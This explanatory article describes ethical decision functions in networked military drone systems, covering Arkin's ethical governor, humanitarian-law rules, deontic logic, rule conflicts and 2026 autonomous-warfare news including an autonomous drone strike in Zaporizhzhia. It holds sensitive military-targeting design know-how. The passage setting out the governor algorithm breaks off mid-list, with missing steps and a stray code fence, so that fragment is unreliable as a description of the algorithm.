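# Ethical decision functions in networked military drone systems

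## Drones in a military system of systems

A military drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Armed forces use drones to watch, listen for radio signals and attack. They increasingly link drones in networks, so that one aircraft finds a vehicle, software on the ground compares its pictures with reports from elsewhere, an officer assigns the task and a different aircraft strikes. An ethical decision function, or ethical function for short, is software in such a network that checks a proposed action against legal, moral and command rules, and permits it, forbids it or refers it to a person. The best-known design is the ethical governor of the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, which checks an action after a robot has chosen it and before the robot carries it out.

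Arkin had a single robot in mind. It is harder to decide where an ethical check belongs in a network, because several machines and people contribute to the decision to attack.

### Independent members

Engineers call a network of this kind a system of systems. The US Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008) applies the term to independent and useful systems that together deliver something none of them delivers alone. Maier (1998) set two more precise tests in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*. The member systems must be able to do useful work if someone takes the whole apart. They must also continue to do such work in practice, under owners who acquire them separately and run them at least partly for their own purposes. Neither test depends on the size of the network or the distance between its members. A missile is not a system of systems,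 because its motor, body and sensor are of no use on their own. An air-defence network of radars, batteries and command centres is one if no single authority buys and commands it all.

A missile's designer can restrain the use of force by building a check into the only path between the decision and the warhead, testing the whole missile and freezing the design. Nobody has that power over a system of systems. Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, stresses that separate organisations manage the members under their own policies and rules. Maier warned of developers who overestimate their control of the whole and therefore provide no mechanism for giving it a critical property, and a check on attacks is surely such a property.

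Maier also concluded that the architecture of a system of systems consists mostly of communication standards. If the standard format for a target report has no field for civilians seen nearby, no ethical function later in the process can take them into account, however good its rules are.

Even a single aircraft can have parts that belong to different owners. The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fly beside crewed fighters, and it has separated their autonomy software from the airframe. One of these jets, the YFQ-44A, has switched in mid-flight between control software from two competing firms, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Testing the aircraft with one firm's software would not show how it behaves with the other's.

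### A lorry beside a block of flats

In a hypothetical mission, four drones fly over a city district from which someone fired rockets the night before. Drone 1 flies high with a wide-angle camera and a heat sensor. Drone 2 is small, flies low and takes close pictures. Drone 3 carries a receiver that picks up radio transmissions. Drone 4 carries a camera and two small guided missiles. Drones 1 and 2 belong to an army brigade, Drone 3 to an allied force and Drone 4 to the air force, and each flies for its owner on other days. A fusion node, which combines reports from several sensors into one picture, belongs to a higher headquarters and also serves other units. The brigade's command post directs the mission.

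A lorry is parked beside a block of flats. The long tubes visible under its tarpaulin may be rocket launcher barrels or scaffolding poles. Nobody at the command post knows how many people are at home.

The commander has limited each strike to 1.0 expected civilian deaths and the whole mission to 2.0. The expected number of deaths is the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability. A strike with a one in ten chance of killing four civilians, and otherwise killing none, has 0.4 expected deaths. Two strikes at 0.9 each would leave 0.2 for the rest of the mission, so a third strike at 0.4 would exceed the mission limit even though it meets the limit for a single strike.

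Both figures are invented, and the law of war sets no such number. A strike that scores 0.4 can still be unlawful, most clearly if the tubes are scaffolding poles.

### From sensor to strike

Drone 1's sensors record a warm engine and a long shape, and its software sends out a report that labels the object a lorry and possible launcher and gives its position, the time and a confidence score. A rule at this stage might bar the label "launcher" for any picture below a set resolution, or require every report to include its margin of error. Such a rule blocks reports, so it can prevent an attack only indirectly.

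The fusion node must then match the reports from Drones 1, 2 and 3 to the same lorry. The main risk is double counting. If Drone 2's operator went to look because of Drone 1's report and copied its label, the node holds two reports that seem independent but rest on one guess. A rule could keep the lorry at "suspected" until two different kinds of sensor agree, with both readings only a few minutes old.

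In the next step, tasking, an officer or software acting for one matches the lorry to an aircraft and a weapon. Most of the checks people associate with an ethical function fit here: whether the target is of a permitted kind and in a permitted area, whether the expected harm is under the limit, and whether a person with the authority has approved. The mission limit of 2.0 more or less has to apply here, because it depends on a record of every strike so far, which Drone 4 may not have.

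By the time Drone 4 reaches the street and points its camera, minutes have passed. If families have come out of the flats in that time, Drone 4's picture may be the only sign of it, so a last check before release can catch what earlier checks could not. Operators can also steer some guided missiles away for a few seconds after launch. After impact, they can only stop the next strike.

Maier described two extremes of centralisation in air defence. In one, a centre fuses all sensor data into a single picture and commands every weapon from it. In the other, each weapon uses its own sensors and operates alone, constrained only by rules of engagement that commanders set beforehand. The centralised design makes better use of the whole situation, but too much information can overwhelm it, and an enemy can attack its command centres. The same trade-off applies in the lorry example. A check at the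 command post can use everything the network has gathered, but its result cannot reach Drone 4 if jamming cuts the link. A check on board still works without the link, but it can use only the data that Drone 4 carries.

### The rules and the software that applies them

Most of the rules come from international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, chiefly the Geneva Conventions and their protocols. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives, which include a rocket launcher but not a builder's lorry. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Precautions are the duty to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, which might mean sending Drone 2 on another pass or waiting for the lorry to reach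 an emptier area. Rules of engagement are the command's own orders on when and how its units may use force. They are often stricter than the law, and they include the limits of 1.0 and 2.0.

An ethical function applies a machine-readable version of these rules, called its constraint set. People choose the rules, write them in a form that software can test, and decide what happens when a test fails. The word "ethical" describes where the rules come from and what they are for. The software does not need to understand why killing is wrong, just as the interlock that keeps a lift still while its doors are open does not need to understand what a fall would do to a passenger.

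Errors in the information from people and sensors therefore affect the function's result. If the fusion node wrongly reports that the flats are empty, the harm estimate will be low and the strike will pass. A strike that passes may still be unlawful, because "excessive" in the rule of proportionality calls for a judgement about a particular attack, while the commander's 1.0 is a cut-off that somebody chose in advance. Software can apply that limit consistently at any hour and keep a running total that a tired officer would otherwise have to remember.

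### Automation, autonomy and autonomous weapons

People use the words "automation" and "autonomy" loosely. An automated machine carries out steps that somebody set beforehand, as when Drone 1 flies a fixed circuit at a fixed height. An autonomous machine, in the engineer's sense, chooses among courses of action according to what its sensors register, as when Drone 2 finds its own way round a crane. The political scientist Heather Roff told the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of technology, that the line between the two is unclear in many real weapons. An ethical function can be part of a network with any amount of autonomy, including very little.

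Neither property makes a weapon autonomous. The US military's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Gubrud (2015), who criticises the directive in other respects, thought this wording helpful because it avoids arguments about free will and moral autonomy. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same test. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports the committee's view that using AI only for navigation or for analysing intelligence does not necessarily make a weapon autonomous.

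"Select" is still hard to define. Roff asked whether it means anything more than "detect", and the question is harder to answer in a network. If the fusion node singles out the lorry, tasking software proposes it and an officer approves it from a list of one, it is hard to say who or what selected the target. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* adds that a single weapon, such as a gun that shoots down incoming rockets, can fit several of the American definitions depending on its operating mode. Tan (2026) discusses the same disagreement in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written after a White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

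The label for Drone 4 can change while its hardware stays the same. If an officer marks the lorry and the software only holds its aim for the last seconds after jamming has cut the link, a person has chosen the target, and soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. If the officer sends Drone 4 to circle the district and strike anything that resembles a launcher, it is an autonomous weapon. Military writers also speak of a human in the loop, who must approve each action, and a human on the loop, who can stop a system that otherwise acts on its own. As Outlook India points out, these terms are not agreed legal classes.

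### Autonomy in 2026

On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the command would have "service-like authorities" and that an interim team called Project Agincourt would prepare for a target date of 1 October 2027. According to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026), the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its existing Defence Autonomous Warfare Group for the 2027 fiscal year, compared with $226 million the year before.

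The command does not yet fully exist. In mid-October, the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) that it "remains a concept". The president can set up a command on his own authority, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the budget and buying powers that Hegseth described may require legislation. Planning was still under way in early December, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new guidance from Project Agincourt's leaders.

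Those leaders describe an aim close to Maier's subject. "The goal is not a particular drone," they wrote in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They want an adaptive system from which commanders in the Pacific and in Europe would each build their own mix. An ethical function for such a force would have to work with combinations of members that its designers had never seen. The tasks that Greenberg Traurig lists for the project's managers concern investment, manpower, force structure and faster buying, but not checks on the use of force.

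Little is publicly known about what autonomous weapons already do in war. The clearest case is from 6 July 2026, when about six small Russian drones with no radio link flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Their operators had launched them towards a petrol station. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Hindustan Times, the software in one drone selected what to hit, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. No check at a command post could have stopped the drone after launch, because it could not receive orders.

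One documented case is weak evidence of how common such attacks are. Both sides in the Russia-Ukraine war routinely use last-mile autonomy, and Ukraine's defence ministry claimed in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, with people still deciding on their use. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, argued that battlefields of fully autonomous drones did not yet exist, that operators had generally chosen the targets or target areas, and that there were no reliable estimates of numbers. Treaty talks ended in November with an agreement to keep working for two more years. In its report on the talks, the Turkish broadcaster Anews noted that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a given attack.

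Investigators often can't tell from the wreckage whether a drone found its own target or held its aim on one that someone had marked, because both kinds of drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer. At Zaporizhzhia, the investigators, who worked for one side in the war, could read the targeting code because the Russians had left the module unencrypted.

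## Turning the law of war and orders into machine rules

A constraint set begins as rules that diplomats, lawyers and officers wrote for people to follow. A programmer can copy the rules that specify a place or a number into software almost word for word. Other rules depend on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", and replacing those words with a measurement changes the rule.

### The treaty articles

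The main source is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty on wars between states. It was adopted on 8 June 1977 and entered into force on 7 December 1978, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, in which the International Committee of the Red Cross prints the official text. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. The core rules bind those states too, as customary law, though states disagree on some details.

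Article 48 contains the basic rule of distinction. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A working rocket launcher meets both conditions, while one wrecked beyond repair probably fails the second. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat them as one. Article 52 makes a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

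The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) weighs expected civilian harm against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both are expectations, so a lawyer judges an attack by what the attacker could foresee, not by how many people died. The rule also covers injuries and damage to homes, which the commander's limit of 1.0 expected deaths leaves out.

Article 57 lists the precautions that people who plan or decide on an attack must take. They must verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give an effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. If two targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians less. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

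Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people who are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

If the enemy parked the launcher beside the flats to shield it, the enemy violated Article 51. Under the same article, the attacker must still meet its duties to the residents.

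### Orders that narrow the law

The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a guide by four serving and retired officers, explains that rules of engagement may forbid a lawful attack but must never permit an unlawful one. For example, a commander may prohibit all attacks with foreseeable collateral damage or those expected to kill a specified number of people, or may order troops to disable a target instead of destroying it.

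The handbook is mostly numbered rules with blanks to fill in. One requires a target to be identified visually and by a chosen number of other means, such as thermal imaging or intercepted radio signals. Another bans information from a named force or source, and the brigade could use this rule to exclude reports from the allied Drone 3. Rules in this form are already close to software. The Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that rules of engagement could regulate military AI in general, because existing international law gives no specific guidance on it.

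Turning the law of war into orders is difficult even when the readers are human. Carswell, a former military lawyer who represented the Red Cross committee to the American and Canadian forces, writes that treaty and customary law do not turn easily into coherent rules of engagement. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, lists converting them further into a form machines can use among the "daunting problems" that remain. Mistakes can therefore enter both when a lawyer turns the treaty into an order and when a programmer turns the order into code.

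### Obligatory, permitted, forbidden

Deontic logic is the logic of duties and permissions. Its standard version needs one basic symbol, O, where O(p) means that p is obligatory. An act is forbidden if there is a duty not to do it, so F(p) is short for O(not p). An act is permitted if it is not forbidden, so P(p) is short for not F(p). Once a programmer has listed every duty, including every duty to refrain, the permissions follow.

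This definition turns silence into permission, which is dangerous in a weapon. Cole and colleagues took the opposite approach. If their rules of engagement do not mention a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond self-defence. A programmer can reproduce that approach with one extra line:

not Authorised(x) → F Strike(x)

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side follows", and x stands for the target. The rule now forbids a strike on the lorry until someone with the power to authorise it has done so, even if no other rule forbids it.

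### Four rules for the lorry

Suppose a clinic on the command's no-strike list stands 104 metres from the lorry. The brigade's constraint set might contain these four rules, in which all the numbers are invented.

| Rule in words | Logical form | Facts the machine must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Protected-site ban: do not strike within 100 metres of a site on the no-strike list. | Distance(x) < 100 m → F Strike(x) | Positions of the lorry and of every listed site, with margins of error |
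| Positive identification: do not strike unless a camera and one other type of sensor have both identified a launcher in the last five minutes. | not Identified(x) → F Strike(x) | Type, time and original source of each report |
| Harm limit: do not strike if expected civilian deaths exceed 1.0, or would take the mission total above 2.0. | H(x) > 1.0 or M + H(x) > 2.0 → F Strike(x) | Expected deaths H from this strike; total M from earlier strikes |
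| Duty to cancel: call off an approved strike if the facts no longer support it. | Approved(x) and Changed(x) → O Cancel(x) | Fresh values for all the facts above; whether the missile has left the drone and can still turn away |

The protected-site ban is stricter than the law, which forbids attacks on a clinic but sets no fixed distance for attacks near one. Poor data can make the ban fail. At 104 metres the lorry is outside the zone, but if its recorded position could be wrong by ten metres, it may be inside. The failure is worse if a clinic is missing from the list, because the condition on the left of the arrow is then false and the ban does not apply.

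The identification rule fails in the safer direction, because if Drone 2's picture does not arrive, "Identified" stays false and the strike stays forbidden. A programmer can give the clinic rule the same property by forbidding a strike unless someone has recently confirmed that no protected site lies within 100 metres. This is withholding by default, the design rule that a weapon stays unused until every required check has passed. It prevents some lawful strikes, because confirmations sometimes arrive late or not at all.

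The duty to cancel comes from Article 57 and differs from the other three rules because it requires an action. The software can obey a prohibition by not releasing a missile, but cancelling may mean sending a message to Drone 4 or steering a missile in flight towards an empty place, if there is one. The software also has to keep testing the facts after approval. The model targeting checklist by Cole and colleagues likewise ends with the attack permitted, but the attackers must continue to monitor and reassess if circumstances change.

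The treaty duty to cancel an attack applies when it "becomes apparent" that the attack should not go ahead. In a network, the evidence may appear on only one drone's camera. The programmer has to decide whether a single report of children in the street is enough to cancel the attack, or whether the fusion node must confirm it first.

### Measurements and judgements

Software can check a map boundary, a time window, the type of weapon or the age of a reading, and it can compare a running total with a set number. Everyone can agree on what the correct answer to each check would be, even though the sensors may be wrong. There is no such agreement for four terms that matter a great deal in a city.

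- *Surrender* depends on what a person means by a gesture, and on whether the person has stopped fighting.
- *Direct participation in hostilities* has no definition in Additional Protocol I. A man who loads rockets into the lorry takes part, and a baker who sells bread to the crew does not. A teenager who tells the crew which streets are clear is a harder case.
- *Excessive* compares dead and injured civilians with a military advantage, and the two have no common unit.
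- *Feasible* depends on what is available at the time. Another low pass by Drone 2 may be feasible at noon and impossible ten minutes later, when its battery is low.

Cole and colleagues' checklist mixes the two types. Nearly all of its eleven steps consist of a yes-or-no question followed by an instruction, so it looks ready to program. Software could answer some of the questions by looking up a record: whether the attackers have authority, whether the target is on a no-strike list, and whether their orders permit any collateral damage. But someone still has to decide whether the target makes an effective contribution to enemy action, whether the attackers have taken all feasible precautions, and whether the harm would be excessive, because the flow chart fixes only the order of these questions.

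In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman names three obstacles for a machine that must follow such rules. The rules are of different kinds, their words shift in meaning, and applying them requires what he calls global reasoning. The lorry case illustrates all three. Software must treat a distance limit differently from a duty to take care. "Near the launcher" means something different for a mechanic than for a resident on her balcony. Almost any fact might matter, such as a wedding in the courtyard or a power cut that has driven people outdoors.

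A programmer might try to get round the problem by using a measurable proxy for surrender, such as both hands above the shoulders for three seconds with no weapon visible. Suppose an earlier blast has wounded one of the launcher's crew in the left arm, and he climbs down from the cab and waves a white shirt with his right hand. Article 41 protects him because he is surrendering, and perhaps also because he is wounded, but the software doesn't record a surrender because he has raised only one hand. Another crew member, preparing to fire, then lifts both arms for four seconds to pull the tarpaulin off the tubes, and the software records this as a surrender.

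Loosening the test to one raised hand would protect the wounded man, but it would also protect anyone who points at the sky or shades his eyes. No threshold gets all these cases right, because the same posture can mean different things. Enemy soldiers who learn the test can also pass it by feigning surrender. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an opponent this way, but the software's designers cannot assume the enemy will obey it.

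Raised hands are still a useful stand-in for surrender if the software treats them only as a possible reason to stop an attack. Their absence should never be enough to show that nobody is surrendering, so somebody has to judge that separately. Engineers could instead avoid a fixed threshold by training software on thousands of examples that lawyers have labelled. But as the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* points out, opaque machine-learning systems may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings, and it remains an open question whether they can comply consistently with distinction and proportionality.

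### When two rules conflict

Families have returned to the flats, so the estimate for a strike on the lorry has risen to 1.4 expected civilian deaths, and the harm limit forbids the strike. The launcher's tubes then begin to rise and turn towards an army camp, where staff expect three soldiers to die if the launcher fires. The constraint set also includes a duty to protect friendly troops from imminent attack.

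Standard deontic logic cannot handle conflicting duties. If a strike is both obligatory and forbidden, the software can derive a duty to both strike and not strike. Since a contradiction implies every statement, it can then derive a duty to do anything. The designers have to decide how to settle such conflicts before one arises.

Careful drafting removes some of them. The duty is to protect the troops, and firing on the lorry is only one way to do that. A radio warning might get the soldiers into shelter in time. If the programmer wrote the duty as O Strike(x), the software would not have a warning among its options. The trigger for the duty also needs careful drafting, because Cole and colleagues hold that no checklist of indicators can conclusively establish hostile intent. Rising tubes are strong evidence of an attack, but the crew could be raising them for maintenance.

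If a strike is the only way left to protect the troops, it matters whether the prohibition comes from the law or from the commander. Article 49 defines attacks as violence against the enemy "whether in offence or in defence", so distinction and proportionality still apply when troops are in danger. The limit of 1.0, however, is the commander's, and Cole and colleagues write that such extra restrictions generally apply to carrying out a mission and not to self-defence. An officer who knows this will read the exception into the order, but software will apply the limit to every strike unless a programmer has included the exception.

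Strict priority is the simplest way to settle the conflict. If prohibitions always outrank obligations, as they do in Arkin's software, Drone 4 holds its fire. Commanders can predict that result and engineers can test it. But the result doesn't depend on how much is at stake. An estimate of 1.01 blocks the strike just as an estimate of 10 does, whether three soldiers are in danger or thirty. Amore (2013), in *Rules of Engagement*, argues that restrictions of this kind contributed to American deaths at Ganjgal in Afghanistan. He also blames a misapplication of the law of armed conflict, so the case is not clear evidence against the written rules.

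Arkin observes that a robot need not protect itself. Losing Drone 4 therefore raises no conflict of this type, and a programmer should not give it a right of self-defence that could outweigh a civilian's life. The conflict remains when the soldiers in the camp need protection.

Weighting compares the amounts by counting each civilian death w times as much as a soldier's. A strike scores 3 − 1.4w, and the software permits it if the score is above zero. Drone 4 therefore fires if w is 1, which gives a score of 1.6, but holds if w is 3, which gives −1.2. The decision changes when w is about 2.14, and no treaty or order supplies a value for w. If the true number of soldiers at risk could be anywhere from two to four, that threshold could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.9. Applying weighting to every rule creates a worse flaw, because a large enough number of soldiers would then outweigh the ban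 on attacking the clinic itself.

Referral hands the conflict to a person, who may know that the camp is already empty. Armies already do this among themselves. The American rules for Baghdad in 2005, quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, left conflicts between different forces' rules to be settled case by case. But referral takes time and needs a working link. If the launcher can fire in 60 seconds and an answer takes 90, the software needs a default for the last 30, and that default amounts to a strict priority. People also do not always have an answer. In a US Army survey from the Iraq war that Arkin cites, 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines reported ethical situations in which they had not known how to respond, despite having had ethics training.

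The three methods suit different parts of the problem. Legal prohibitions should have strict priority, because no commander can lift them. The system can refer a command limit to the officer who has the power to change it, and withhold fire by default if no answer comes. Weights are safest for ranking options that have already passed every prohibition, such as two lawful directions of approach.

### Who writes and changes the rules

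National authorities, or the governing body of an international organisation with its members' agreement, approve rules of engagement. Cole and colleagues recommend a drafting cell under the operations staff, with legal and policy advisers and specialists in air, land or sea warfare. A commander who finds the rules inadequate sends a formal request for a change, and higher authority replies with an authorisation. Commanders may tighten the rules for their own forces but not loosen them. Higher authority can also keep a permission dormant until a named commander activates it.

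An ethical function adds programmers to this chain, and they can unintentionally change an order's meaning. *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019), a study for the Dutch defence ministry, proposes that designers build in core rules of engagement containing the principles of humanitarian law, and that mission commanders add the rules for each operation through an open architecture. In the lorry case, the core would contain the ban on attacking civilians, and the mission rules would contain the figure of 1.0. Arkin's design protects its core by requiring two people to authorise any change.

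Even so, the officers who approved the original need to check the programmer's version. They could run it on cases with known answers, including a lorry at 99 metres and one at 101. Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the same ministry, suggests that rules of engagement may eventually have to change from instructions for operators to rules for particular weapons, which would make the comparison easier. It would still be incomplete, because political leaders sometimes attach a plain-language account of their aims to help commanders respond sensibly to unforeseen events, and that account has no obvious place in a list of conditions.

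In the survey that Arkin cites, just under 10% of soldiers and marines reported that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. Unlike a printed card, a software constraint set can record who changed a rule and when, and can reject changes from anyone without the authority to make them. In a network, though, the allied owner of Drone 3 may have different rules, and a drone without a link may still have an outdated version.

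### Law as a minimum

A lawful strike can still be wrong. The law allows an attack on enemy soldiers while they sleep, even if they could easily be captured. It requires feasible precautions, but people who want to attack may take a narrow view of what is feasible. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that attackers must aim at a military target and also try to reduce foreseeable harm to civilians, accepting risk to themselves if necessary. His argument is very strong when another look would risk only Drone 2, an uncrewed machine. On this view, a function that applies only the legal rules should not be called "ethical".

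The opposing view is that a weapon should apply only rules that states have publicly agreed. People disagree about morality, and a supplier's private convictions have no authority over a soldier or a civilian. Commanders also need to predict what the weapon will do. Moral reasoning can loosen restraints as well as tighten them, since software designed to save the most lives might calculate that an unlawful attack would save some. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether a future machine should refuse orders that are unlawful, that breach the rules of engagement, or that merely appear immoral. The law provides a public standard for refusing unlawful orders, but somebody would have to choose the moral standard for refusing immoral ones.

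Treaties are "publicly agreed", but rules of engagement often are not. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) notes that the American standing rules are classified secret, and the Baghdad rules of 2005 became public through WikiLeaks. Almost all reviewers of the Sanremo handbook thought the rules for real operations had to be classified. A function that applied only public rules would therefore have to drop the commander's limit of 1.0, which would give the people in the flats less protection.

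The argument holds in a narrower form, in which every rule should come from an authority that can answer for it and moral additions should only restrict what the law allows. Ethics can then enter through the commander's orders, as when a commander forbids attacks expected to kill children. Some moral questions do not fit into orders, because they have no yes-or-no answer. *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017) proposes green, amber and red ratings for buyers of such systems, to supplement the legal review of new weapons. It deliberately sets no number of red ratings that would rule a system out. Buyers have to provide their own justification, which must be stronger the more red and amber ratings a system receives.

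## Checking an action before it is carried out

A constraint set has no effect until software compares it with a proposed action. Arkin's ethical governor makes this comparison just before a robot fires. Engineers at the US Naval Postgraduate School check the whole mission plan before the vehicles set out. Under newer proposals, a system trained on examples, such as a large language model, would make the judgement.

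### The ethical governor

Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype of the governor in 2009 with money from the US Army. They named it after the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the controller, which chooses the robot's actions, and the hardware that carries them out. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, treats unethical lethal responses as a subset of all the lethal responses a robot could make. If the controller proposes one from this subset, the governor replaces it with no action or with an acceptable alternative.

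The governor must first turn sensor data into statements it can check against its rules. The robot's perception software gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty. People set the certainty required for each class before the mission. An evidence generator combines these results with maps and orders to produce statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It produces a new set of statements each time the controller proposes an action.

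Long-term memory holds prohibitions from the law of war. Short-term memory holds the mission's rules of engagement, which can be prohibitions or obligations. Each entry contains a condition for the software and an explanation in words for the operator. The prototype's conditions use propositional logic, which is simpler than deontic logic because it only combines statements that are true or false. For example, the ban on attacking cultural property applies if the software has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. The condition does not define "near", so whoever programs the evidence generator has to choose a distance. A lawyer who reviewed only the list of rules would miss that part of the legal judgement.

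In plain words, the algorithm works like this:

The ethical decision function checks each attack the controller proposes. It first checks whether someone has authorised force and accepted responsibility, and whether there is a military need. If any of these conditions is not met, the system holds fire. The function also checks whether the target has been identified with the required certainty.

If the answer to the preceding check is no, the system holds fire. Otherwise, it checks whether any active prohibition applies. If one does, the system holds fire, reports and replans. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it also asks friendly forces to take a prisoner. If no prohibition applies, the system checks whether any active obligation requires the attack.

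If not, hold fire.
  5. Search for the weapon and release position that do least harm.
     Is the harm acceptable for this target?

If not, hold fire.
  6. Attack with that weapon from that position.
```

Step 4 is stricter than the law. A lawful target is not enough, because the governor also needs an order that requires the attack.

In step 5, the software starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It rejects positions that break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected collateral damage. If the damage would still be too high, it tries a less effective weapon. The acceptable level of damage depends on the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. Arkin's group invented these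 values for the demonstration. If a commander rated every target 5, this step would reject few attacks.

The first published version of the algorithm had no branch at step 5 for holding fire. It optimised the choice of weapon and then attacked, although the accompanying text required the governor to hold fire if no choice was acceptable. Arkin and colleagues added the missing branch in their later version.

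Suppose Drone 4's controller proposes a strike on the lorry. The perception software classifies the lorry as a launcher with a certainty of 0.93, above the commander's minimum of 0.90. The clinic is outside the 100-metre zone, no other prohibition applies, and the brigade's orders require attacks on launchers within range of the army camp. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.9 for a missile from the east and 0.4 for one from the south, so the governor chooses the south and permits the strike.

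An engineer can prove that this algorithm never releases a weapon while an active prohibition tests true, as long as every route to the weapon passes through the governor. The proof holds whatever the controller proposes, which makes the design attractive when the controller is a trained system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. But the proof doesn't show that the statements in the evidence list are true. If the perception software mistakes scaffolding poles for the tubes with a certainty of 0.93, every step of the algorithm can work as designed and the missile will still hit a builder's lorry.

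### What the demonstrations tested

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft. They set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy target it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack.

In one scenario, which Arkin and colleagues modelled loosely on a real event, enemy soldiers gather for a funeral in a cemetery inside the permitted zone. The evidence generator records a cultural landmark nearby, which triggers a prohibition, so the governor stops the attack and reports the reason.

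In the other scenario, an enemy convoy is between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. An order to engage convoys obliges the drone to attack. The governor rejects positions from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and finds one that spares both. The people in the taxi might still die, but the governor allows this because of the convoy's importance.

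The governor protected the apartment building by keeping it outside the area of structural damage. In the prototype's invented weapon data, this bomb causes structural damage within 500 feet and can harm noncombatants within 2,000 feet. A building between 500 and 2,000 feet away would avoid structural damage, but people inside or just outside it could still be hurt.

Both scenarios gave the governor correct information about who the enemy was and where the buildings stood. Neither included a clinic missing from the map, a family mistaken for soldiers, or a report that arrived late. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that telling targets apart accurately is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". The demonstrations therefore show that the logic works as intended when the evidence is correct, which is a much easier problem than the case of the lorry in the street.

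### Restrictions after unexpected harm

Arkin's group also designed an ethical adaptor, which restricts a robot after an attack does more harm than the governor predicted. The adaptor keeps a running total in a variable called guilt, but Arkin and colleagues do not claim that the robot feels anything.

After each strike, the robot compares the harm it observes with the estimate made before release. If the difference exceeds a set amount, the adaptor adds to the total:

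guilt added = a × (weighted harm − the robot's threshold)

The factor a is 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. In the published example, a drone helicopter bombs a target after predicting no civilian deaths and no damage to buildings. The bomb kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building. Each death counts 1 point. Exceeding the acceptable level of civilian casualties by one step counts 50, and doing the same for building damage counts 25. The mission has medium importance and the threshold is zero, so the sum is:

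0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The total has a maximum of 100. Each class of weapon has its own cut-off, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons, and a total of 57.75 is enough to switch off the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with smaller Hellfire missiles and again kills more civilians than predicted, which brings the total to the maximum. The adaptor then switches off every weapon until people have reviewed the mission. An operator can override the adaptor by explicitly accepting responsibility. Otherwise the total can only rise, so a good result later in the mission cannot restore a weapon.

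The original sum also includes a term for friendly casualties, whose weight is infinite so that a single one produces maximum guilt. There were none in this example, so the term is zero times infinity, which is undefined. Standard computer arithmetic gives "not a number", and any test of whether that exceeds a threshold comes out false. A programmer who copied the formula literally could disable the safeguard without noticing.

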